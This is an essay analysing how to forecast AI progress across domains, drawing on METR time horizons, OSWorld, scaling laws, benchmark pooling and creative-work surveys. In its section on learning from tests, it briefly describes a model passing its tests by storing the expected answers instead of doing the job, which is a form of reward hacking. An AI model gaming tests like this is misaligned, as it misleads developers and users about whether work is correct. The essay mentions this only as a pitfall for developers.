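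Trombetti told TNW that machine translation would reach human level within the decade for "at least" the top ten languages and texts of average complexity, but might never do so for some rare languages. The human lead in Icelandic and Estonian is therefore consistent with the forecast. However, the company's sample covered only six languages, so the forecast assumed that the other top-ten languages would follow the same trend.

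### From translation to "singularity in AI"

More broadly, Translated claims to have measured the speed at which AI approaches "singularity", a term that usually refers to machines becoming smarter than people. In support, the company says many AI researchers believe that solving translation is the closest thing to AGI, because language is the most complex problem in AI and requires an accurate model of reality.

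This is plausible for some sentences. To translate "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a translator may have to work out what "it" refers to, since the two nouns may have different genders in the target language. But a system can translate this sentence correctly without being able to plan a project or check its own work. By 2025, AI systems had beaten professional references in several language pairs, yet the best agent in the Remote Labor Index that October passed only 2.5% of freelance projects. The argument could avoid this objection by counting translation as solved only when AI handles every difficult text as well as the best translators do, but TTE on ordinary commercial work in six languages can't predict when that will happen.

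Trombetti also argues that machine translation predicts "what is coming next in AI". TNW supports this with the example of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Researchers applied it to translation in 2017, about a year before OpenAI used it in GPT, though TNW says the gap was many years. The example shows that a method can spread from translation to other domains, but not that those domains will reach human level on a similar schedule.

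Progress elsewhere in AI now also influences machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best AI system in the 2025 evaluation, is a general-purpose model, and most of that year's participants built their systems on large language models. A recent fall in editing time would therefore partly result from this broader progress, which makes it less useful as an early sign of that progress.

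## Carrying a trend from one kind of output to another

Translated used its editing times to forecast AI progress in translation, then claimed that the same times also showed how fast AI in general was approaching human level. The second claim depends on a rule for inferring progress in a target domain from progress in the source domain. Forecasters seldom state which rule they use, but most use one of four.

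### Four transfer rules

Suppose that in blind tests held every January, AI-generated illustrations won 5% of comparisons with professional work in 2020, 10% in 2021, 20% in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. Suppose also that AI-generated songs won 10% of comparisons with professional songs in January 2024. The table shows four ways to forecast when songs will reach 50%. All the numbers are invented.

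| Rule | Assumption | Calculation | Songs reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same slope | Songs improve as fast as illustrations did, from a lower level | The best-fitting line for illustrations rises 11.5 points a year, so 40 points take 3.5 years | Mid-2027 |
| Fixed lag | Songs follow the same path as illustrations, a set number of years later | Illustrations were at 10% in 2021, so songs are three years behind | January 2027 |
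| Same crossing time | Songs take as long as illustrations to get from amateur to professional level | Illustrations took four years, and songs reached amateur level in January 2022 | January 2026 |
| Shared driver | The same cause, such as training compute, improves both | Songs need 64 times as much compute, which doubles every eight months | January 2028 |

The result of the same-slope rule depends on the scale. If the forecaster fits the line to the log-odds of winning instead of the percentages, songs reach 50% about half a year earlier. The rule also assumes that a gain of 10 points is equally hard in both domains.

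A forecaster who assumes a fixed lag doesn't have to choose a curve, because the forecast for songs copies the path that illustrations took. But that path only extends to the level illustrations have already reached. The lag may also shrink. If a new method improved illustrations in 2022 and developers can apply it to songs immediately, songs can get the same improvement without a three-year lag.

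The crossing-time rule requires only an amateur and a professional level in each domain, not a common measure across domains. It can't give a date until the target domain has reached amateur level. The shared-driver rule can give a date before then, but the forecaster must know how much of the driver the target domain needs, which is usually unknown.

When both domains improve along straight lines with the same slope, the first two rules give the same date. This is why the portraits and film clips in the earlier example were three years apart at every level.

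### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

Kwa and colleagues had measured time horizons only on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other domains had similar trends. It is the most direct test of the same-slope and fixed-lag rules.

The researchers used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many AI models and some indication of how long the tasks take people, and they ran almost no new experiments. They assumed that a model's chance of success falls along a logistic curve as tasks take people longer, and they allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The parameter β sets how steeply the curve falls.

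Many leaderboards publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both β and the horizon. For these, METR set β to about 0.6, the average from its software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. With this β, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

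Some of the human times are rough. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, timed himself on contest mathematics and got 24 of 28 questions right. For programming puzzles, he used the approximate times they had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. On METR's own software tasks, the horizons calculated from overall scores were usually within 25% of the original horizons. The calculation was less accurate for LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, where the true β is much higher than 0.6, so the horizons seemed to grow too fast.

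In software, competitive programming, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, and these horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for computer use, in which a model operates programs and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

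The same-slope rule therefore works tolerably for computer use and badly for driving. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings, which is 7 months at the fastest of these rates, 20 months at 6 months per doubling, and 5.5 years at Tesla's rate. The Tesla figure is also the least certain. It comes from drivers' reports of how far the car went before a person had to take over. METR converted those distances to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. METR also says that Waymo, a competitor, is probably far ahead, so Tesla's trend may not represent self-driving in general.

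Time horizons don't suit every domain. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about clips under 2 minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this small decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR left the benchmark out of its main analysis because video length predicted difficulty poorly. Creative work may have the same problem, since success in the Remote Labor Index did not fall for projects that had taken a professional longer.

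METR's results don't cover generated images, music or film, and no comparable study of those domains seems to exist. The nearest substitute is Arena's ratings. The top rating rose by about 21 points a month for images between October 2025 and November 2026, and by about 22 for video between March and September 2026. These similar rates mildly support the same-slope rule between images and video, but we can't tell from them which is closer to professional quality.

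### Converting a gap into a lag

If two domains have the same doubling time, a forecaster can convert the gap between their horizons into a lag. Let the source domain's horizon now be h and its doubling time d. The target domain's horizon is G times shorter, so after t months it is

(h/G) × 2^(t/d).

This equals h, the source's current horizon, when 2^(t/d) = G. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

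lag = d × log₂(G).

| Gap | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months | 5.5 years |
| 50-fold | 11 months | 23 months | 34 months | 9.4 years |
| 100-fold | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months | 11.1 years |

As in Kwa and colleagues' forecast, an error in the doubling time matters most. With a 50-fold gap, a doubling time of 8 months instead of 4 adds 23 months to the lag. The 4-month figure is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for software since 2019, which would make the lag for a 50-fold gap about three years.

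The formula gives a fixed lag only if both domains keep the same doubling time. Suppose the source has a horizon of one hour that doubles every 4 months, and the target has a horizon 50 times shorter that doubles every 6 months. The target takes 34 months to reach one hour, so the lag at that horizon is 34 months. The source takes 30 months to reach 167 hours, or one month of work, and the target takes 78 months, so the lag has grown to about four years.

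Gaps are likely to be much larger outside the domains researchers have measured. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A 1,000-fold gap corresponds to a lag of 3.3 years if horizons double every 4 months, and almost 17 years if they double every 20 months.

### Did computer use follow two years behind?

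METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the software and reasoning domains, based on a gap of about 50-fold in March 2025. Scores on OSWorld, one of its two computer-use benchmarks, provide a partial check. OSWorld contains everyday desktop computer tasks, such as copying results from a spreadsheet into a table in a report. People completed 72.36% of them. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) reports that people's median time was about 112 seconds and that the best AI system in May 2025 scored 42.5%.

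The date when AI passed the human score depends on which systems count. The developers of OSWorld distinguish general models, specialised models trained only to operate computers, and agentic frameworks that combine several models (XLANG's *OSWorld* explains the categories). A system of each kind passed the human score on a different date:

- In October 2025, AGI, Inc. reported 76.26% for a specialised agent.
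- In December 2025, Simular (2025) reported 72.6% for an agentic framework. On the 360 tasks that AGI, Inc. counted, its lead over people would be less than one task.
- In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 75.0% for a general model, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2. The Next Web (2026) covered the launch on 5 March.

The companies reported these results themselves. The human score comes from the original version of the benchmark. XLANG has since corrected more than 300 problems with the tasks and scoring, so people might do better or worse on the current version.

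By a rough calculation, METR's estimate implied that this crossing would come in November 2025. METR lengthened the human times to account for people's failures, which turns 112 seconds into about 2.6 minutes. With β at 0.6, a model that matches the human score on tasks of that length has a horizon of about 8 minutes. If the software and reasoning horizon was 100 minutes in March 2025, a 50-fold gap puts computer use at 2 minutes. Reaching 8 minutes would then take two more doublings, or 8 months. The specialised agent crossed a month before the forecast date and the general model four months after it, so the forecast would have been fairly good.

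The lag is harder to estimate. Counting back from 100 minutes, we get a horizon of 8 minutes for software and reasoning models in early 2023 if the horizon doubled every 7 months, or in early 2024 if it doubled every 4. Computer use therefore reached 8 minutes between just under two and just over three years later. METR's estimate of "about two years" is plausible but may be a little short.

A human-level score on two-minute tasks also doesn't mean that AI can do long jobs on a computer. Researchers have since built harder computer-use tests, including one whose median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. If the two-year lag holds, the computer-use horizon should reach about 100 minutes in early 2027, with the best models completing roughly half of such tasks.

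In May 2025, Ho made the bolder forecast that OSWorld scores would exceed 85% by the end of the year. The three systems above were still about 10 points short. The human score was a much easier target than near-perfect performance, and a lag that accurately predicts when AI will reach one of these targets can be wrong for the other.

### Years from beginner to superhuman

The level of performance can transfer even worse than the slope. Ho recounts AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu's point that a similar analysis of chess would have given AI horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. Those computers could not have done a day of office work. Chess had a long history by then, and together with two other domains it provides a test of the crossing-time rule.

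AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, estimated how long computers took to pass through the range of human ability in several domains.

| Domain | Beginner level | Superhuman or trained level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| ImageNet classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

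These intervals are poor substitutes for one another. Adding the chess interval to the date when computers reached beginner level on ImageNet gives 2061, which is 46 years too late. Adding the ImageNet interval to the beginner date for Go gives 1990, which is 27 years too early. Using the chess interval for Go gives a date between 2017 and 2036, depending on when Go programs first reached beginner level. The 2017 date is correct, but it requires that the first Go program, written in 1968, already played as well as a beginner.

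The dates depend on debatable choices. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its 1957 start date from an unsourced chart that gives a machine an Elo rating of about 800. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The study's end date is the year when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902, above Garry Kasparov's 2851. The more famous date is 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, but one match doesn't establish which player was stronger overall. Using 1997 would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

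AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) does not treat the match as proof that AlphaGo was the better player. But a version released that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, so Grace considers 2017 a reasonable date for AI reaching the top human level.

AI Impacts had to set the human levels for ImageNet itself. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the beginner level at 81%, the median score of five people who tried the test. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, scored 84.7%, which is above that level but below the best of the five scores, 89%. If the best score had been used instead, the crossing would have taken less than three years. The upper level comes from one trained annotator with an error rate of 5.1%, because nobody practises ImageNet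 classification seriously enough to show how good people can get. People have competed at chess for centuries, so its range from beginner to champion is much wider.

The difference between three years for ImageNet and 49 for chess may therefore partly reflect the width of the human range rather than the speed of progress. Before applying either interval to music, a forecaster would have to decide whether the gap in skill between a beginner and a professional composer is more like the gap between two people labelling photographs or the gap between a novice and Kasparov.

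### Scaling laws for images, video, text and mathematics

A trend could carry over more reliably from one domain to another if the same cause drives progress in both. The best-known evidence for a shared cause comes from scaling laws, equations that relate a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained similar neural networks on images, video, pairs of images and captions, and mathematics problems, and compared the results with earlier ones for text.

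All these models learn to predict the next token, a small piece of data such as part of a word or the colour value of a pixel. The *loss* measures how poorly they predict it. Henighan and colleagues found that the same kind of equation described the loss in every domain they trained on:

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α.

C is training compute. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because the data are partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. The table gives this multiple for some of the fitted exponents.

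| Data | Exponent α | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 38 times as much |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 59 times |
| Images of 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Video | 0.14 | 140 times |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,000 times |

Text had an exponent of only 0.048, but it isn't directly comparable to the others because Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the irreducible loss for text. The best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grew roughly as C^0.7 in every domain, so developers could use similar rules to decide how large a model to train.

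The similar equations justify a forecast that more compute will improve predictions of images, video and text, but not that all three will reach any particular level together. At the growth rates Kwa and colleagues cite, compute doubles every 6 to 10 months. Halving the reducible loss would then take 2.6 to 4.4 years for the smallest images but 5 to 8.3 years for those of 32 × 32 pixels.

The differences are far larger for a near-perfect model. Henighan and colleagues estimated the compute needed to bring the reducible loss down to 1 nat per image, only about 1.4 bits of information, for the same photographs at three resolutions. Their estimates were about 1,900 petaflop-days for 8 × 8 images, 17 billion for 16 × 16 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ for 32 × 32. One petaflop-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a whole day. Even if compute doubled every six months, models of the 32 × 32 images would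 reach this threshold 38 years after models of the 8 × 8 images.

An image generator doesn't need to model every pixel perfectly to make pictures people like, as Henighan and colleagues acknowledge. By 2022, public image generators were making attractive pictures much larger than 32 × 32 pixels. A forecaster who had treated 1 nat per image as the threshold for matching human work would have been wrong by decades.

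In a newer study of image generation, the rate of improvement depended greatly on the measure used, even within one set of models. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) trained 12 sizes of model, from 18 million to 2 billion parameters, on ImageNet. The loss fell in proportion to C^−0.13, where C is compute, while the average share of tokens predicted incorrectly (the error rate) fell in proportion to C^−0.011. If these trends continued, 1,000 times as much compute would reduce the loss by 59% but the error rate by only 7%. Neither figure measures how many more people would prefer the pictures to a photographer's.

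A model with low loss can still improve in useful ways. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to recognise what was in a picture. Recognition kept improving with model size even when pixel prediction had almost stopped improving. The small remaining differences in loss apparently contained a lot of information about what was in the picture.

Two domains could have the same loss curve and still reach human quality years apart. Suppose illustrations and songs have the same reducible loss today and the same exponent, 0.15. Viewers accept illustrations as professional once that loss has halved, but listeners notice wrong notes and don't accept songs until it has fallen to a quarter. Illustrations then need about 100 times as much compute, and songs about 10,000 times. If compute doubles every eight months, illustrations reach human quality in 4.4 years and songs in 8.9. The forecaster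 has to ask listeners to find the acceptable loss for songs, because the curve doesn't show it.

### A common capability factor

Instead of compute, the shared driver could be a general ability that helps a model on many tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated such a factor from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their equation is

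score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. C is now the model's capability rather than compute, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply the score rises with capability. A model with capability equal to the difficulty scores 50%.

The frontier of capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The strongest model listed, GPT-5, had a capability of 2.65. A forecaster could use these numbers to estimate when models will reach a given score on a new test that has only a few results so far. If the test's difficulty is 3.2, the best model should reach 50% on it one year after GPT-5.

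When the human score on a test isn't 50%, the date AI reaches it also depends on α. Suppose two tests both have a difficulty of 3.2 and a human score of 90%, but α is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. A model needs to gain ln(9)/α units of capability to go from 50% to 90%. At the same rate of improvement in the shared factor, that takes 1.3 years on the first test and 4 years on the second, so AI reaches the human score almost three years later on the second.

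On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the factor accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. It also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons well. But a single number doesn't capture specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

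For generated media, the more serious problem is the choice of benchmarks. One of the 38 scores story-writing, but none scores generated images, music or film. The method also needs models tested in both domains. A specialised song generator can't answer mathematics questions, and a text-only model can't produce audio to be scored. Without any models in common, adding 10 to the capability of every song generator and the difficulty of every song test would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. The fit could therefore rank song generators against each other but couldn't compare them with language models. Systems that produce both text and media could provide the link if researchers tested them on both.

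### Choosing the fastest domain, and how to correct for it

A forecaster who picks the source domain because it has improved fastest will usually overestimate its true speed of improvement. Suppose eight domains improve at the same true speed, but chance errors make some look faster. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the fastest-looking domain will be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. The excess is about 0.6 standard deviations with two domains and 1.9 with twenty.

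For example, suppose the true speed is 8 points a year and each measured speed has a standard error of 2.5 points. The fastest domain will typically appear to improve by about 11.6 points a year, so a gain of 40 points, which really takes five years, will seem to take only 3.5.

Pooling corrects for this by moving each measured speed towards the average:

pooled speed = w × own speed + (1 − w) × average speed,

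where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the domain's own speed, and τ is the standard deviation of the true speeds across domains. If the true speeds differ a lot, w is close to 1 and each domain's estimate depends mostly on its own measured speed. If the measurements are noisy or the true speeds are similar, w is close to 0 and the average counts for more.

Suppose the measured speeds, in points a year, are 14 for images, 11 for speech, 9 for video, 8 for translation, 7 for stories, 6 for code, 5 for songs and 4 for 3D models. The average is 8 and the variance is 10.9. With a standard error of 2.5, chance accounts for 2.5² ≈ 6.3 of that variance, which leaves about 4.6 for τ². The weight w is therefore 4.6/10.9, or about 0.42. Pooling lowers the estimated speed for images from 14 to 10.5 and raises the one for songs from 5 to 6.7.

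If songs still have to gain 40 points, they need 2.9 years at the measured speed of images, 8 years at their own measured speed, and about 6 years at the pooled speed. The pooled estimate uses evidence from the other domains without assuming that songs improve as fast as images.

Pooling is most useful when the target has little data of its own. If the forecaster had only two tests of songs and the standard error was 5 points, w would fall to about 0.16 and the pooled speed for songs would be 7.5. If the forecaster had a current score but no trend, the best estimate would be the average speed of 8 points a year, which implies a wait of five years. But the speed of a new domain could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 13 points a year, so the wait could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 years.

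Averaging the speeds works only if they are on a comparable scale and the domains in the pool resemble the target. METR warns that researchers may build benchmarks in domains where they expect rapid progress. If progress is unusually fast in every pooled domain, the average will be too high, and pooling will move the forecast for the target towards it. Someone who pooled only coding, mathematics and science questions would have expected Tesla's driving horizon to double every few months instead of every 20 months.

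## Why different kinds of output improve at different speeds

Pooling data across domains gives a plausible estimate of how fast AI songs will improve even when few have been tested, but it doesn't explain why some domains improve faster than others. A forecaster who knows the reasons can often tell in advance whether a target domain will improve faster or slower than average. Four causes account for much of the difference: the supply of human examples, the difficulty of finding errors, the length of a finished work, and the tendency of some qualities to improve long before others.

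### The supply of human examples

Irpan's 2022 forecast that diffusion would spread beyond images depended on how much work people had already put online for free. He could think of little besides text, pictures, audio and video that existed in such quantities. Researchers had built datasets for subjects such as protein folding and theorem proving, but these took deliberate effort, which limited their size.

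A generator needs many examples because it learns which features usually occur together. Ten million pictures of dogs cover most poses, coats and kinds of light, which a model can combine into a new dog. A model trained on only a hundred has to guess whatever they don't show. The examples should also come from people. Irpan cites Whisper, a speech-recognition system whose developers found that many online transcripts came from older recognition software. They removed transcripts with signs of this, such as missing commas, so that Whisper wouldn't learn to imitate that software.

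Video followed, as he expected, but it came after images despite the huge supply on YouTube, so plentiful data makes progress likely but doesn't determine when it will happen. Music partly fits his argument. Services now turn a written request into a finished song, but agents in the Remote Labor Index could not transcribe a piece of music. To learn transcription, a model needs recordings paired with correct scores, and people have uploaded far fewer of those than recordings alone.

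People also share far fewer 3D models than photographs. Irpan mentions a 3D generator that got around this shortage by using an image model to score its results. This method helps with how an object looks, but probably less with whether its parts fit together. GPT-5.5's bathroom design for the Remote Labor Index had the same weakness, since the picture was attractive but the 3D model was crude. That is only one project, and an agent using design software differs from a dedicated 3D generator.

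Contest mathematics was one of the domains that improved faster in METR's comparison, although Irpan had named theorem proving as a field with limited data and doubted that models could yet learn from their own output. A computer can often check a mathematical answer, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the correct ones without a person writing each example.

### Correct code and good-enough pictures

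Programmers had also put a great deal of code online by 2022, so a shortage of examples can't explain why some forecasters expected code to lag behind images. *Art Isn’t Dead, It’s Just Machine-Generated* (2022), by Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, gave a different reason for predicting that AI would replace artists "long before" programmers.

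They argued that a program has to be correct, and that checking generated code takes a person nearly as much effort as writing it. They cited a study in which 40% of AI-generated programs had security flaws when the task invited a known, high-risk kind of mistake. Pictures have no such strict requirement, so someone can type a request, look at a dozen results and pick one in under a minute. In their own trial, each picture cost about $0.001 in computing, so an artist who charged $10 for an hour's work would cost 10,000 times as much.

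A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much. Suppose a job takes w minutes by hand, checking the AI's version takes c minutes, and the version is usable with probability p. If it isn't, the person does the job by hand. The expected time is

c + (1 − p) × w,

which is less than w only if c is less than p × w. With invented numbers:

| Job | By hand | Checking | Usable | Expected time with AI |
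|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, checked line by line | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 60% | 74 minutes |
| Illustration | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 90% | 7 minutes |
| Program that has passed automatic tests | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 95% | 18 minutes |

The first two rows show the situation that Appenzeller and colleagues described. The last row shows how it could change if software finds most of the errors in a program before a person looks at it. Code would then lose much of its disadvantage.

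Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, sells Claude, and is not a typical employer of programmers. The figure is also a share of lines, which is a poor measure of how hard the code was to write. But even a much lower share would be a large change from 2022, when Appenzeller and colleagues put the productivity gain from coding assistants at a factor of two or less.

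By October 2025, two of the forecasters had changed their emphasis. In *The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack*, Appenzeller and Li (2025) call software development the first huge market for generative AI. They describe agents that work for long periods without a person and run automated tests on their own code, as well as services that build a working application from a written request. In 2022 the group had expected programmers to make applications full of generated art much sooner than artists would make applications without programmers. By 2025 both were possible, at least for simple applications.

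### What happened to illustrators

Illustrators have lost work too. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) covers a survey by the Association of Illustrators, and Znews' *Ngày càng nhiều họa sĩ minh họa mất việc vì AI*, a Vietnamese report, gives more figures. Of the 549 illustrators surveyed in 2026, 46% had lost work because a client chose AI, compared with 32% in 2025. More than half had earned less from illustration over the past year. Clients had asked 36% to copy, refine or redraw AI images. The 2025 figure apparently comes from a survey of 5,000 people, so part of the increase may reflect differences in who answered.

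Surveys that ask artists whether they have lost work to AI can't show how many it has replaced, because one lost commission is enough for a "yes". People who have lost work may also be more likely to reply. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports on a survey of a British association with about 3,000 members, of whom 600 responded. If none of the others had lost work, the share among all members would be about 12%. Respondents also reported a 10% rise in income over the year.

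Broader samples show smaller effects. In a Japanese survey with 24,991 responses, about 12% of creative professionals had lost income to generative AI in the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Semafor's *AI is not replacing artists but is changing how they work* describes an analysis of Gallup polls in which the artists most exposed to AI worked slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2022. Much of the recent improvement in image models came after that, so the analysis doesn't rule out a later decline in hours.

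None of this supports the prediction that AI would replace artists long before programmers. AI has taken some commissions from artists and does much of the typing that programmers used to do, but it has not replaced either group. There are no comparable measurements of the two occupations here, so claiming that programmers came first would be equally rash.

The argument about checking has held up better than the prediction. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much code. It also uses Claude as a reviewer, but estimates that this would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Pictures also need careful checking when they must be exact. A festival poster with a spelling mistake is useless however good it looks, and the publisher of the children's book has to check the fox on all 24 pages.

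### Learning from tests

Strict correctness makes errors expensive for users, but it also gives developers a way to train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, points out that clear criteria for success make this easier. For code, a simple version works like this:

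1. Developers give the model a programming problem and a set of tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs.
2. The model writes 16 different programs.
3. A computer runs them. A program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so passing programs get +0.75 and failing ones get −0.25.
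5. It adjusts the model to make the choices in the passing programs more likely and those in the failing programs less likely, then moves to the next problem.

If all 16 programs fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that solves it 1% of the time has only a 15% chance. Human examples therefore still matter, because they make the model good enough that some attempts succeed, and code had both the examples and the tests.

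A program can also pass its tests without doing its job. If the tests cover only three inputs, it can pass by storing the three answers. Developers need tests that make this hard, and these are easier to write for a sorting program than for a whole website.

In one example of a task with fixed checks, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small AI training program run faster while still passing the same correctness tests. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, but the comparison with a person on the same task is still striking.

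### Why taste is harder to score

No test can determine whether a song is moving, so developers have to ask people. If each listener picks the better of two songs 60% of the time, it takes about 65 listeners for the majority to be right 95% of the time, whereas a computer can check a program by running its tests once. Longer works also take longer to judge. The graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' study of office work spent over an hour on each comparison, so a million comparisons would take at least 500 working years.

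Developers can instead train a second model, such as ImageReward, to predict human votes and use its predictions as scores. These scores cost little to produce, but the generator learns to make whatever the second model scores highly, even where those scores are wrong. If the voters liked saturated colours, the generator may make every picture garish.

People's standards also change with what they have already seen, as José Luis Ricón argues in a 2022 essay on his blog, Nintil. Language models learn to predict likely text, but readers want interesting text, and what counts as interesting depends on who is reading and when. Explaining Mercury's orbit with general relativity would have been sensational before Einstein and is routine now. Ricón gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the openings of several essays and kept the best of about three continuations for each. He preferred the original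 every time, even though the generated text often sounded human.

Software can check some parts of creative work, such as whether a poster contains the right words or whether a recording lasts three minutes. Those parts should therefore improve faster than originality, and a forecast based on them would give too early a date for work that depends on taste.

### The frames of a feature film

Long works have more places to go wrong. Ricón illustrates this with a two-hour film at 24 frames a second, which has

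2 × 3,600 × 24 = 172,800 frames.

If each frame is good with probability p, independently of the others, all of them are good with probability p^172,800. For this to be at least 90%,

p ≥ 0.9^(1/172,800) ≈ 0.9999994.

The generator could therefore spoil only about one frame in 1.6 million. For a two-minute clip, the limit is one in 27,000. Ricón concluded that the image models of 2022 were far from reliable enough for a film, but he also noted that frames aren't independent, that viewers might forgive a few bad ones, and that a filmmaker can try again. Each of these makes the requirement much easier to meet.

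Suppose viewers forgive up to ten bad frames. The film then passes 90% of the time if it averages seven bad frames, or about one in 25,000.

Now suppose the film consists of 1,200 six-second shots, and the frames in each shot are either all good or all bad. The film then has 1,200 chances to fail instead of 172,800. Even if viewers tolerate no bad shots, the generator can spoil about one shot in 11,400. This is still demanding, but the required reliability has dropped from 0.9999994 per frame to 0.99991 per shot.

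Retries make the largest difference. If a take is good with probability s, a filmmaker needs 1/s takes on average to get a good one. The table shows how much footage the whole film would require. The last column shows how many bad shots the film would contain if the filmmaker mistakenly accepted 1% of bad takes.

| Takes that are good | Takes for 1,200 shots | Footage to watch | Bad shots in the film if 1% of bad takes slip through |
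|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,333 | 2.2 hours | 1 |
| 50% | 2,400 | 4 hours | 12 |
| 20% | 6,000 | 10 hours | 46 |
| 5% | 24,000 | 40 hours | 192 |

Even if only one take in 20 is good, a filmmaker who never misjudges a take can find all 1,200 shots in a week of viewing. The film then needs a very good checker rather than an almost perfect generator.

The table is too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out consistency between shots. Shot 800 has to match the faces, costumes and rooms in earlier shots. Ricón saw related faults within single clips, where a bear's eyes and a ship's sails appeared and vanished. He suggested having AI build a 3D bear once and then animate it, as a studio would, so that the bear stays the same throughout. Current video models accept reference pictures, which serve a similar purpose. Retries also can't help if the model can't produce a particular shot at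 all, and a film may be boring even if all 1,200 shots are faultless.

Tests can show which part of a large program has failed, and an agent can repair that part without starting again. Length therefore slows progress most where nobody can check the work piece by piece. This may be why, in the Remote Labor Index, projects that took professionals longer were not harder for agents.

### Steady progress that looks sudden

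Length also affects the shape of a trend. Suppose a system makes short films of 100 shots, and the share of bad shots halves every year:

| Year | Average number of bad shots | Films with no bad shots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.000003% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 4 | 2% |
| 4 | 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 1 | 37% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 61% |

A forecaster who counted only faultless films would find almost none for three years, and then the number would rise rapidly. Even in year 3, a test of 50 films would have a 43% chance of including no faultless ones. A forecaster who counted bad shots would see the same improvement every year.

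Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this reasoning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent from small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which falls smoothly as p rises. They acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but the approximation matched the pattern of the published results.

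"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. GPT-3 models of different sizes multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The share of completely correct answers jumped with model size, while the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell gradually. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

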